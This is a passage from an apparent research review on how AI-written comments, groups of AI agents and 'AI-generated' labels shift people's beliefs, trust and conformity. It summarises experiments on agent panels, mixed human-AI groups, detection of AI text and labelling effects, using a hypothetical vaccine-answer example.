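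Li and Aral measured how much people trusted an answer, but not how far they adopted its claims. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* found, with 2,004 participants, that AI answers can change attitudes even without audience comments. An experiment that combines AI answers with comments would therefore need one group that sees the answer alone, one that also sees human comments, and one that also sees AI-written comments making the same points. It would have to measure participants' beliefs about tetanus boosters before and after, and ask them at the end who they thought had written the comments.

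## Experiments with groups of openly artificial agents

In the experiments described so far, participants could believe that the reactions they saw came from people. Other researchers have told participants that all the other voices came from machines, so their work is a better guide to comments with an "AI-generated" label. It still differs from the vaccine example because the agents chatted with participants or gave them advice, and none commented on a finished AI answer.

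### A second listener

Rikuo Sasaki and Michimasa Inaba tested the closest thing to an artificial audience for AI output in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*. They had 480 Japanese adults chat with an AI agent that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three-quarters of the participants, a second agent named Yuu joined the chat as a fellow listener. Both agents had robot icons, but Yuu's was pink like the participant's, and its messages appeared on the participant's side of the screen.

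Yuu's first messages always expressed doubt about the advice. In two conditions, the researchers changed its instructions at the third of five turns so that it began to agree, and in another it stayed doubtful to the end. Before the persuasion started, some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning. The researchers call this chat an icebreaker. In one of them, the model wrote that Yuu often left things piled on a desk.

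The table compares attitude change, on a five-point scale, with the change among people who talked to the persuading agent alone. Each condition had 120 participants.

| Second agent | Attitude change compared with no second agent | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Icebreaker, then comes to agree | +0.27 | No |
| No icebreaker, comes to agree | −0.16 | No |
| Icebreaker, stays doubtful | −0.36 | Yes |

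Neither condition with a persuaded agent differed significantly from having no second agent, whereas the doubtful agent clearly reduced attitude change. Sasaki and Inaba report in their abstract that attitude change improved when Yuu accepted the advice, but this improvement was relative to the doubtful agent and was significant only after an icebreaker. Participants also rated the persuading agent about 0.4 points more persuasive when Yuu agreed than when it stayed doubtful, though neither version's ratings differed reliably from those with no second agent. A friendly agent that comes to agree may still have a modest benefit, since the 0.27-point difference is not far below the one that reached significance.

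Sasaki and Inaba also asked participants how far they had accepted the advice at each turn. Acceptance jumped at the third turn, when Yuu began to agree. But Yuu's early doubts had pushed acceptance below the level among people with no second agent, so part of the jump made up for that earlier drop. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, while rereading it. Before they started, they had also practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded, which probably made Yuu's change of mind easy to notice.

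No participants met a doubtful agent without an icebreaker. We therefore can't tell whether a doubtful stranger would have done the same harm, or whether the doubt had an effect because participants had got to know the agent. The second possibility is plausible because the icebreaker made the agreeing agent more influential, by 0.43 points. If friendliness strengthens influence in both directions, the harm from an unfamiliar doubter would be smaller than 0.36.

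The measure of attitude is also unusual because it compares two different questions. Before the chat, participants reported how often they ate three meals a day, and afterwards how often they would like to. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so participants could show a "change" even if the chat had no effect on them. Random assignment should make this gap similar across conditions, so comparing them is still useful. But the scores reflect intentions, and nobody checked what participants ate.

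### How many agents

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Tianqi Song, Yugin Tan and colleagues varied the number of agents to test whether group size matters. They told 94 participants to expect a discussion of self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The prepared arguments were the same whether one agent presented them all or several took turns. Lee and Nass had similarly used one voice or five to present the same book reviews.

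Participants who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one.

When the agents agreed with participants, opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.25 with one and 0.13 with three. Only the difference between five and three was significant. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt like a threat to participants' freedom and provoked resistance, while five supporters did not. They didn't measure resistance, though, and with about 30 people in each group, chance could easily have put three agents first on one outcome and last on the other. A workshop study, *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), also counts against a fixed limit. Its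 participants discussed two paintings, and five agents shifted their opinions significantly more than one did.

Song and colleagues found clearer evidence that groups create pressure. Participants rated how obliged they felt to agree on seven-point scales. For self-driving cars, the average was 3.83 with five agents and 3.13 with one, and for video games it was 3.72 and 2.92. In written answers, one person who faced a single agent mentioned pressure, compared with four who faced three agents and six who faced five. One participant said the agents were "kinda like mean girls but with AI" and described them as a high school clique.

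Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated this pressure. A separate host agent ran the discussions, and some participants said its remarks about the other agents agreeing made them feel left out. Participants in the five-agent group were also almost seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people in that group reported more pressure, about 0.035 points more for each year of age difference on the topic of cars. At that rate, age alone would explain 0.23 of the 0.70-point difference between five agents and one.

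*More Isn't Always Better*, by Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba, examined how the number of AI advisers affects decisions that have right answers. The study recruited 348 people, of whom 260 received advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant made 50 predictions of a single kind: whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Those with advisers answered, read each adviser's prediction and explanation, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models that were each right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o turned their reasoning into sentences. Participants were right 64 percent of the time on their own.

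Having three advisers helped more than having one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64 to 68 percent. Predictions about reoffending did not improve significantly, and five advisers did not significantly beat one on any task.

If the advisers' mistakes were independent, the majority of a panel would be right much more often than any single member:

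$$P_3 = 0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) \approx 0.78 \qquad\qquad P_5 \approx 0.84$$

Someone who always followed the majority would then gain about five more points from the two extra advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba take the lack of such a gain as one sign that participants weren't simply counting votes. This evidence is weak because all the advisers for a task came from one larger model trained on the same 500 cases. Their mistakes probably overlapped, so the fourth and fifth opinions would have added little even for someone who always followed the majority. The same problem is more severe for comments written by a single language model.

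### Unanimous groups and single dissenters

The split of opinion within a panel mattered far more than the panel's size. Tsuchiya and Baba found that larger panels did not consistently make people change their answers more often, but people changed their answers about twice as often when all three advisers opposed them as when only two did. The table shows the averages for panels of three. The last two columns measure overreliance, meaning how often participants gave up a correct answer to follow a wrong majority.

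| Task | Changed to the majority's answer: unanimous | Changed to the majority's answer: split | Gave up a correct answer: unanimous | Gave up a correct answer: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 68% | 35% |

Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them was usually sensible. Doing so led to errors only when every adviser made the same mistake, and because those cases were rarer, the overreliance figures are imprecise. Confidence also depended on whether the panel agreed. On the income task, it rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from zero to six after unanimous advice, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice.

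In panels of five, a single dissenter considerably weakened the majority's influence. Participants switched to the majority's answer on reoffending 67 percent of the time when all five advisers agreed and 38 percent when four did. On dating, the figures were 65 and 42 percent. The drop on income, from 88 to 74 percent, was not significant.

This reaction is stronger than the arithmetic justifies, at least if the advisers are independent. Suppose a participant who is right 64 percent of the time disagrees with four advisers and agrees with one, and each adviser is right 70 percent of the time. The majority's lead of three advisers multiplies the odds that it is right by (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7. The participant's own judgement divides them by 0.64/0.36, or 1.8. The majority would still be right about 88 percent of the time. Overlapping mistakes would lower this figure, so the participants' instinct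 may have been more accurate than the formula. Participants may also have been responding to the cases themselves, since Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the disagreements at random, and advisers split over people who were hard to classify.

Resisting the majority did not make people more accurate. When participants predicting reoffending initially disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right 67 percent of the time after unanimous advice and 37 percent of the time with one dissenter. A dissenter makes people less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong. When panels split three to two, accuracy didn't improve on any task, and some participants described the conflicting advice as confusing.

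In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Soohwan Lee and Kyungho Lee, 2026), 127 British and American participants each discussed two topics with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. One was a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other was a question of value, such as whether customers must always tip in restaurants. The researchers varied how the agents disagreed. For some participants, all three agents opposed the participant's initial position. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. For the rest, one agent opposed it at first, and the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

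On questions of value, people moved about 11 points on a 100-point opinion scale in all three conditions. The next table gives the results for factual statements, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Distance measures movement in either direction, while net movement measures only how far people ended up from their starting position towards the opposing side.

| Factual statements | Three opponents | One opponent, two supporters | Supporters change sides |
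|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved after round one | 21 | 19 | 11 |
| Distance moved after round four | 39 | 28 | 24 |
| Net movement towards opponents, average of all rounds | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Gain in confidence (0 to 100), average of all rounds | 16 | 10 | 20 |

By the end, participants who faced three opponents had moved further than those in either of the other groups, but not reliably further towards the opponents' position. Net movement was about as large when one agent disagreed and two took the participant's side. Many participants who faced three opponents went back and forth or became surer of their original view. In that group, 46 percent crossed from one side to the other at least once, compared with 26 percent of those with one opponent and 37 percent of those whose supporters changed sides, though these differences are not statistically significant.

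The experiment's full results don't support the simple claim that majority consensus inflates confidence, which Lee and Lee (2026) make in a workshop paper on it, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*. Confidence rose on average in every condition, and it did not rise significantly more with three opponents than in the other two. The clearest difference was that people whose supporters changed sides ended up more confident than those who had one steady opponent.

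The comparison between these two groups also shows how noisy the experiment is. Both groups had one opponent and two supporters for the first two rounds. Yet by the end of round two, the model's estimate of net movement was about 13 points in one group and zero in the other, so a gap of that size can arise by chance. Over the last two rounds, net movement grew by about nine points in the group whose supporters changed sides and by less than one point in the other. This is consistent with a visible change of mind being persuasive, but the result is too uncertain to establish that. No group answered five times without any agents, so some of the movement may also come from being asked repeatedly.

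Lee and Lee did not report whether participants became more accurate. The agents opposed each participant's first answer whether it was right or wrong, so the same three opponents could correct one person and mislead another. A lone opponent may have done so well because it was sometimes defending the correct answer. An agent arguing that koalas are marsupials can give better reasons than two agents defending the claim that they are bears.

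Like the lone dissenting adviser, the doubtful synthetic comment about the vaccine could weaken the influence of the four favourable ones if it seems to come from a separate source. But it could also make the whole set look less staged. Whether one objection helps or hurts an answer probably depends on how good the objection is and whether anyone responds to it. Sasaki and Inaba detected no lasting harm from Yuu's doubts when Yuu later came to agree.

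### What made users resist

Lee and Lee asked participants to describe what had influenced them, and several of those who faced three opponents complained that the agents kept making the same point and added nothing new. Others found the agents' unanimity suspicious, and one thought it "looked coordinated or scripted". In the workshop paper, Lee and Lee report that such impressions often led people to defend their original view more firmly. On factual statements, 10 of the 41 people with three opponents moved steadily towards the agents, seven moved steadily away, and 24 wavered.

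The suspicions were correct. One model wrote all the agents' messages, using a setting that makes its output more consistent. The researchers gave the agents the full conversation to limit repetition, but this was evidently not enough. A company that uses one model to write five comments would have the same problem, and readers who notice five versions of one sentence might trust the answer less than if there had been no comments.

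Agreement with the participant could also look suspicious. Some participants dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and saw the lone opponent as more independent. They changed their minds when the opponent gave evidence they could check, and one mentioned the exact years and definitions it had quoted. Vague or repeated disagreement came across as stubbornness. Participants trusted groups with one opponent more than groups with three, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Two agents in the more trusted groups were on the participant's side, which would explain much of the difference. However, participants rated the lone opponent only slightly lower than the supporters.

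People reacted differently when agents changed sides without explanation. When other agents began to join the minority, one person reasoned that they must have missed something. Another was confused by the sudden shift and went along with it without being convinced. People who saw no reason for the switch suspected that it was orchestrated, correctly, since the researchers had scheduled it. An agent that explained why it had switched might have avoided this problem, but Lee and Lee did not compare explained and unexplained switches.

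These accounts are useful for forming hypotheses but less reliable as evidence about causes, since people may have decided to reject the agents first and looked for faults afterwards. One participant, described as facing three opponents, said that all the AIs had "aligned with what I already thought". Either this person misread the discussion or the agents did not always oppose people as intended.

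Noticing that agents are scripted doesn't guarantee that people will resist them. Most of Song and colleagues' participants recognised that the agents were AI with scripted responses, and many still described them as polite, respectful and understanding.

### Friendliness and human faces

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether advisers become more influential when they look and sound human. They showed 88 new participants panels of three AI advisers with photographs of real faces, personal names and a conversational tone. A separate check confirmed that people saw these advisers as more human-like, with more personality and intentions of their own.

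Neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly on any task. Participants changed their answers to match the majority in 63 percent of cases on income, compared with 64 percent for the plain panel, 41 percent compared with 40 on reoffending, and 52 percent compared with 45 on dating. With about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect on dating. The researchers also compared the new participants with people they had recruited earlier, which is less reliable than assigning everyone at random at the same time.

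The human touches did change some impressions. In the dating task, participants agreed more strongly that the AI could save them effort (an average of 4.19 versus 3.30 on the zero-to-six scale). In the income task, they felt more in control of their decisions, although added pressure from faces would be expected to have the opposite effect. Pressure may still have affected some people, since those in the income task who felt more of it from the human-like panel also followed the panel more. One participant said the third adviser, William, was a bit pushy.

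This result seems to conflict with Lombard and Xu's ranking of cues, which treats a face as sufficient to produce a social response. A still photograph beside a prediction may be too weak a facial cue, or people may respond socially without changing their decisions. The result suggests that adding profile pictures to openly artificial commenters would have little effect on what users believe.

The icebreaker in Sasaki and Inaba's experiment had a larger effect than the photographs. For several minutes, an agent asked participants about their habits and sympathised with their answers. That could have built familiarity or trust, or it could have put them in a better mood for talking about their lifestyle. Someone reading a comment under an answer has had no such conversation with the commenter.

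### Does agreement among agents count as evidence?

Song and colleagues concluded that groups of agents exert normative but not informational influence. Participants felt more pressure from larger groups but did not report being more persuaded or find the arguments more convincing. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several AI agents as the same underlying system repeating itself. Lee and Lee, in contrast, found their clearest effects on factual statements, where informational influence should be strongest. Tsuchiya and Baba describe their results as an important counterexample to Song and colleagues.

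Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Song and colleagues asked participants whether the agents had influenced or persuaded them, and whether the arguments were accurate and convincing. They did not ask whether agreement among the agents made a claim more likely to be true. The arguments were the same in every group, so participants would be expected to judge them similarly. Questionnaires also showed little in the other experiments. Lee and Lee found no difference between conditions in how much people thought they had changed their minds, even though their views on factual statements had shifted by considerably different amounts.

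The choice of measure also makes Lee and Lee's results look more opposed to Song's than they are. If people had treated three agents' agreement as strong evidence, they should have moved further towards three opponents than towards one. Three opponents did change how far people moved, but not their net movement. Lee and Lee showed that unanimous opposition unsettles people on factual questions, but not that it convinces them.

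Tsuchiya and Baba's results are harder to reconcile with Song's, because their participants clearly moved towards unanimous panels. Some gave informational reasons, such as that the majority "seemed more correct". Ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on the seven-point scale for panels of three and five, and did not rise significantly with panel size. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Predicting a stranger's income has a right answer that participants couldn't work out for themselves, while opinions on self-driving cars depend partly on values. Tsuchiya and Baba also cite earlier research in which people conformed to robots more readily on uncertain judgements than on simple perceptual ones.

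Song's experiment may show the same division. The larger shift towards three agents appeared on the question of whether violent video games contribute to youth violence, which is at least partly factual, but not on whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads. The experiment covered only two topics, so the difference could have many other causes.

None of these results isolates the effect of the social cue. An agent that argues supplies reasons as well as a show of support, and in most of these experiments the two increased together. A different task or measure would not separate them. If each of Lee and Lee's agents wrote once per round, participants with three opponents read twelve messages against their view and none in its favour, while those with one opponent read four against and eight in favour. Tsuchiya and Baba's unanimous panels gave three or five explanations for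 the same answer, and they were unanimous mostly about the clearer cases. Yuu's continued doubts included objections to the advice, which might have reduced attitude change even if the persuading agent had raised them itself and failed to answer them.

Song and colleagues came closest to doing so, because they kept the prepared arguments the same and changed only how many agents presented them. Agents in larger groups could also endorse one another, with lines such as "I couldn't agree with Cody more", which add support without adding a reason. Most of the vaccine comments are of this kind, so this experiment gives the most relevant estimate for them, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between three agents and one. But the estimate comes from just over 30 people in each group and is one of several comparisons, so the true effect is probably smaller. The participants also knew that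 the agents were AI but not that the researchers had written one list of arguments and divided it among the agents, and a label that revealed this might have changed the result.

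## What changes when people know the source is artificial

Most experiments with openly artificial agents had no human group for comparison, so they can't show whether people would have influenced participants more. Eun-Ju Lee and Clifford Nass made that comparison in 2002, with majorities that participants believed were either people or computers. They concluded in their subtitle that interacting "via computers differs from interacting with computers".

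Xu and Lombard (2017), in *Persuasive computing*, report that participants in Lee and Nass's research trusted four agreeing partners more than one when they believed the partners were human. Computers had less effect. Aharoni and Fridlund list this research among studies in which computers drew considerably weaker social responses than people did. They say most studies with a human comparison group also found weaker responses to computers, even when researchers changed only whether the partner was labeled a human or a computer. They name one exception.

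If this applies to comments, going from one comment to five should help an answer more when readers think people wrote the comments than when they think the comments are artificial. The experiment with five synthetic voices doesn't contradict this, because customers had written those reviews and the website identified them as customer reviews.

In Xu and Lombard's own experiment, participants held a discussion with several computer agents, and some participants shared a colour with the agents. Sharing a colour made people identify with the agents as a group, and those who identified more also conformed more. But how far they complied with and trusted the agents depended on how much the agents felt like real humans, which suggests that artificial groups may lack influence when they don't feel human. The researchers measured this feeling and did not assign it, so people who already liked the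 agents' suggestions may have described the agents as more human.

The shared colour had more effect here than the "blue team" name did in the 1996 teammate experiment. Xu and Lombard took the idea from research on anonymous online groups. According to that research, people who know little about the individuals in a group think of themselves more as members of it and follow its norms more closely. If so, identical grey icons might give a set of comments more group influence than five different faces would, which could help explain why human photographs added so little to Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of AI advisers.

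### Robots and virtual agents

Several researchers have repeated Asch's experiment, or something like it, with machines in place of his actors. Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) used a group of robots and found no significant conformity. Vollmer and colleagues (2018) found that robots influenced children but not adults. Bruce Bower reported for *Science News* that the 60 British adults they tested usually went along with three human peers who gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. With 60 people divided among the conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the robots clearly had less influence than the people.

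The result for children is harder to interpret because there was no human group for comparison. It shows that robots can influence a child, but not that they do so as strongly as other children would.

Salomons and colleagues (2018) did find conformity among adults. Thirty people played a game with three robots in which no answer was objectively right. Everyone gave a preliminary answer and then a final one, but only participants in one of the two conditions saw the robots' choices in between. Those participants switched to the robots' choice 29 percent of the time. The others made the same switch 6 percent of the time by coincidence, so seeing the robots' choices accounted for about 23 percentage points.

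The kind of task probably explains much of the disagreement. In Asch's task the main reason to give a wrong answer is to avoid standing out, and adults apparently don't mind standing out among robots. In the game, participants had no clear answer of their own and could take the robots' agreement as a hint. *EASP Seedcorn Grant Report*, by Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, cites a similar finding that playing immersive video games made people conform more to computers' judgements, especially when the material was ambiguous.

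*Under Pressure* (Hertz and Wiese, 2018) compared how much people conform to groups of humans, robots and computers. Each participant joined one kind of group and did both an analytical task and a social one. On the analytical task, people conformed to all three kinds of group to a similar degree. On the social task, they conformed more as the group became more human-like. A later experiment, *Mixing It Up*, used five groups with different proportions of humans and machines. It found more conformity on the analytical task than on the social one, where conformity rose with the number of humans.

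These results suggest that machines lose influence mainly on subjects that people think machines don't understand. A tetanus schedule is closer to the analytical task, so with an "AI-generated" label, the vaccine comments might lose less influence than comments about whether a doctor was kind.

Moral judgements were not the expected weak point for machines in one experiment. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett published it in 2024 as *Moral conformity in a digital world*, which Ewelina Krajczyńska-Wujec summarised for SWPS University. In the first study, 103 people judged others' moral character in private, then again two weeks later in the presence of real people. Under group pressure, they changed their private judgements 43 percent of the time on average. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

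In the second study, 138 people faced a group of avatars in virtual reality. Some believed that humans controlled the avatars, and others believed that an AI did. Participants conformed 28 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the two groups. If the groups were about equal in size, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller tendency to conform more to humans.

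The fall from 43 to 28 percent may reflect the move from a real room to a virtual one. It doesn't show that artificial groups have less influence, because the lower figure includes the supposedly human avatars.

Virtual reality may be a special case. A human-controlled avatar and an AI-controlled one can have the same body and voice, so the only difference is what the participant believes. Kyrlitsias and Michael (2016) warned in *Asch conformity experiment using immersive virtual reality* that the choice between the two could be a key influence on results. But in a later study cited by Bocian and colleagues, both kinds produced conformity. Lombard and Xu's theory would attribute this to the strong cues of a humanlike body, which text comments lack.

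The table covers experiments that had both a human and an artificial group, or groups that participants believed to be such.

| Experiment | Judgement | Influence of the artificial source compared with the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Eun-Ju Lee and Nass | Opinions of a unanimous majority | Weaker |
| Vollmer and colleagues, adults only | Length of lines | Much weaker |
| Hertz and Wiese | Analytical task | Similar |
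| Hertz and Wiese | Social task | Weaker |
| Bocian and colleagues | Moral character, in virtual reality | No significant difference |
| Zhong and colleagues | Medical diagnosis | Similar as information, weaker as social pressure |

Zhong and colleagues' distinction fits most of the other rows. Machines seem to influence people about as much as humans do when their agreement could be a clue to the right answer, and less when the only reason to agree is to fit in. The moral judgements are the main exception. Someone reading alone has little reason to fit in, so knowing that the comments are artificial may reduce their influence less than the experiments with lines suggest.

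### Groups that mix people and AI agents

In the experiments described so far, participants knew or believed from the start what kind of group they faced. Online, people often have to guess. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using groups of 24 in which anywhere from none to three-quarters of the members were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, members paired off at random and described the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody knew whether a partner was a person or an agent.

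Afterwards, the human participants reviewed nine of their exchanges. For each one, they judged whether their partner had been a person or an AI and rated, from one to five, how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was 0.46 points lower for partners they judged to be AI (95 percent confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.67). The estimate adjusts for the description's length and its similarity to the participant's own description and to the group's.

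People were less willing to adopt descriptions from supposed AI partners in the groups where agents made up half the members or fewer. In the group where agents made up three-quarters of the members, willingness was 0.88 higher for supposed AI partners. But that group had only six people, who could have given at most 54 ratings in total.

The researchers did not assign these identities, so we can't tell whether participants' beliefs about identity affected their opinions of the descriptions or the other way round. Human-led groups settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while agent-led ones preferred "triangle" and "asymmetrical". A participant who disliked a list of shapes could have concluded that an AI wrote it. In that case, the dislike led to the judgement about identity, and labelling a description as AI-written would not necessarily make people dislike it.

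People's stated reluctance also didn't stop them from following the agents. Once agents made up a third of the group, people moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards theirs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents all running on the same model, which meant their descriptions were similar from the start and changed little. Their wording therefore came to look like the group's norm, and people were more willing to adopt descriptions close to it.

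People in the group with the most agents agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with the fewest agents did. They used the common wording but seem to have had a low opinion of it, which suggests compliance without acceptance.

Five comments from one model could create a false norm in the same way, since they might all praise an answer in similar terms. However, the game gave people a reason to match their partners regardless of their opinion of those partners, which a reader of the vaccine page doesn't have.

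The result about the share of agents is also less certain than the small p-values suggest. Chen and colleagues count three agents in the group with the lowest share and six people in the group with the highest, which implies that they ran only one group of 24 at each level. The members of each group influenced one another for 40 rounds, so they aren't 24 independent cases. One persuasive person could have changed a group's result. Agreement fell sharply when agents made up a third of the group and recovered when they made up three-quarters, but showing that the share of agents caused this would take several groups at each level.

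### Whether readers can tell

Whether knowing the source matters in practice depends partly on whether readers can identify it themselves. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people threads much like the vaccine page, each with one post and its first five replies, and asked them to pick out the replies written by bots. Participants correctly identified whether a bot or a person had written a reply only 42 percent of the time.

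The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The human replies may also have been unusually hard to recognise as human, because their writers played assigned characters, with instructions in the same form as the bots' prompts. Participants felt less comfortable reading replies that they believed came from bots. A reader who wrongly suspects that a real patient's comment is artificial might react the same way.

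More recent models haven't made the task easier. In Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, 214 people judged LinkedIn posts. Each saw one human post from before 2020 and three that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small open model had rewritten. They were right in 49.1 percent of cases, wrong in 37.7 percent, and said they didn't know in the rest.

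This figure is close to chance, but participants had some ability to tell the posts apart. Among those who gave a definite answer, 50 percent recognised a rewritten post as AI-altered, while 25 percent mistook a human post for an AI-altered one. With equal numbers of each kind, they would have been right about 63 percent of the time. Their main mistake was to assume that a person had written the post unless something suggested otherwise.

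A set of comments gives readers more chances to become suspicious than a single post does. If readers flagged each comment at the rates in this experiment, and did so independently, the chance of flagging at least one of five would be:

$$\text{AI comments: } 1 - (1 - 0.43)^5 \approx 0.94 \qquad\qquad \text{human comments: } 1 - (1 - 0.22)^5 \approx 0.72$$

Most readers would then suspect something in both cases, so their suspicion would be weak evidence of who wrote the comments. These figures are also too high for ordinary reading, because Joos and colleagues asked people to look for AI, and people reading a web page aren't asked to do that. The models had only edited human posts, and comments that a model wrote from scratch might be easier to spot.

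Readers didn't lose trust in posts that raised no suspicion. Rewriting by AI changed perceived trustworthiness by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale. When the models were told to add an idea that wasn't in the original post, readers rated the result 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts the models had simply refined. An invented pharmacist could make a comment seem more trustworthy in the same way, since readers can't see where such a detail comes from. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't make their posts harder to detect. Participants recognised 45 percent of these posts as AI-written, compared with 39 percent of the simply refined ones.

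*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found that even people with experience of machine learning couldn't reliably tell which research paper abstracts a language model had written. The 69 participants were nevertheless confident in their judgements, and their beliefs about the authorship affected how clear and credible they found the abstracts.

Readers can't rely on style, so they mostly depend on the information on the page. Gausen and colleagues point out that a company can leave a label off, and that people stop noticing labels they see all the time. They propose that AI systems always disclose that they are AI when a user asks. This could work for a chatbot, but a reader can't question a comment already on the page, and would have no particular reason to try.

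### Labels on arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* is the clearest test of a label on persuasive text. GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each participant read one message, which was attributed to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to no one. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.

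Support rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, so the AI label could have removed up to about 30 percent of the message's effect. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the lack of a significant difference.

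Age was the one exception, as older readers responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers warn that they chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and that both labels claimed expertise, which a plain "AI-generated" label under a comment does not do.

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4 write eight posts about food and health, four true and four false, in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Each post appeared either without a label or under a red notice that its content had been "detected as being generated by AI". In China, 433 people rated the posts' credibility on a five-point scale. The table gives the average difference in credibility between a labelled true post and each other kind of post, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

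| Post | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.21 | 0 |
| False | −0.63 | +0.09 |

The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false ones by 0.71. People rated true posts 0.83 points above false ones without the label, and about the same as false ones with it. Lawmakers intend the label to prompt careful reading, but it appears to have left people unable to tell true posts from false ones.

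No single mental shortcut explains both changes. If the label made people think of machines as objective, it should have helped the true posts too. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see AI as competent but cold, which might add authority to a bare factual claim but count against a careful explanation. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, which were the opposite of what they had predicted in both cases.

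The label's effect depended somewhat on people's attitudes to AI. For posts about food, it raised the credibility of false posts by 1.42 points among people with relatively favourable views of AI and by 0.69 among those with more negative views. The label also lowered the credibility of true posts more among people with negative views. Lin and Zhang think the generally favourable view of AI in China may explain why their results differ from Western ones, but their study had no Western comparison group.

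Eight posts are too few to support a general rule about true and false information. Something else about the four false posts, such as a confident tone, could have interacted with the label. Joos and colleagues describe a larger experiment in which Li and Yang (2024) put an AI label on both AI-written misinformation and human writing and found no significant effect on credibility or perceived accuracy. Li and Aral also found no reliable loss of trust when they labelled an answer as AI output. On this evidence, a label probably changes people's response to informative text only a little in most cases, though Lin and Zhang's result suggests that it can sometimes do harm.

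Lin and Zhang removed usernames, likes and comments from their posts, so their experiment shows how a label affects a claim by itself, not how it affects an audience's reaction to the claim.

### Labels on endorsements

None of these experiments labelled a bare endorsement, and there are good reasons to expect a different result if one did. Unlike a bare endorsement, an argument gives readers something to assess. Given the claim that a policy lowered prices in three countries, readers can ask whether it is plausible and relevant, whoever wrote it. The researchers who tested the policy messages similarly suggest that factual, logical writing may be credible regardless of its source. They expect a larger penalty when a model writes personal, human-sounding appeals.

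"Same as my pharmacist told me" is an appeal of that kind. Its only support for a ten-year booster interval is that somebody heard it from a pharmacist. If a model wrote the comment, that conversation never happened, so the label takes away the reader's reason to believe the comment as well as lowering their opinion of the commenter.

The difference is easy to see if we divide a comment's value as evidence into two likelihood ratios, one for the reasons it gives and one for the fact that this source supports the claim:

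$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L_{\text{reasons}} \times L_{\text{source}}$$

Suppose again that the reader starts out 60 percent sure of the answer. Each endorsement has a ratio of 1.75, as in the earlier example, and the other ratios in the table are invented. The last column is for a reader who concludes from the label that the company would have generated support for any answer, so the source ratio falls to 1.

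| Comment | Ratio for reasons | Ratio for source, no label | Belief without a label | Belief with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 2 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| One endorsement | 1 | 1.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Five endorsements that seem independent | 1 | 16.4 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The label reduces the effect of the argument by three percentage points and the effect of the five endorsements by 36. The second reduction would be smaller for a reader who thinks the model honestly assessed the answer once, and that reader would end at 0.72 after five endorsements. In practice the two ratios aren't entirely separate, because people may check an argument less carefully if they trust its source.

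Some existing evidence fits this distinction. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues using Airbnb host profiles that were all written by people. Participants trusted hosts less when they believed AI had written the profiles, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A profile is mostly a person vouching for themselves, so its value depends on who wrote it. Akpinar and colleagues report a similar split in research by Rae. An AI label did not change how much people trusted the quality of a text, but they thought its creator was less qualified and less hard-working. Akpinar and colleagues also cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which admitting to using AI reduced trust in the people and organisations that did so.

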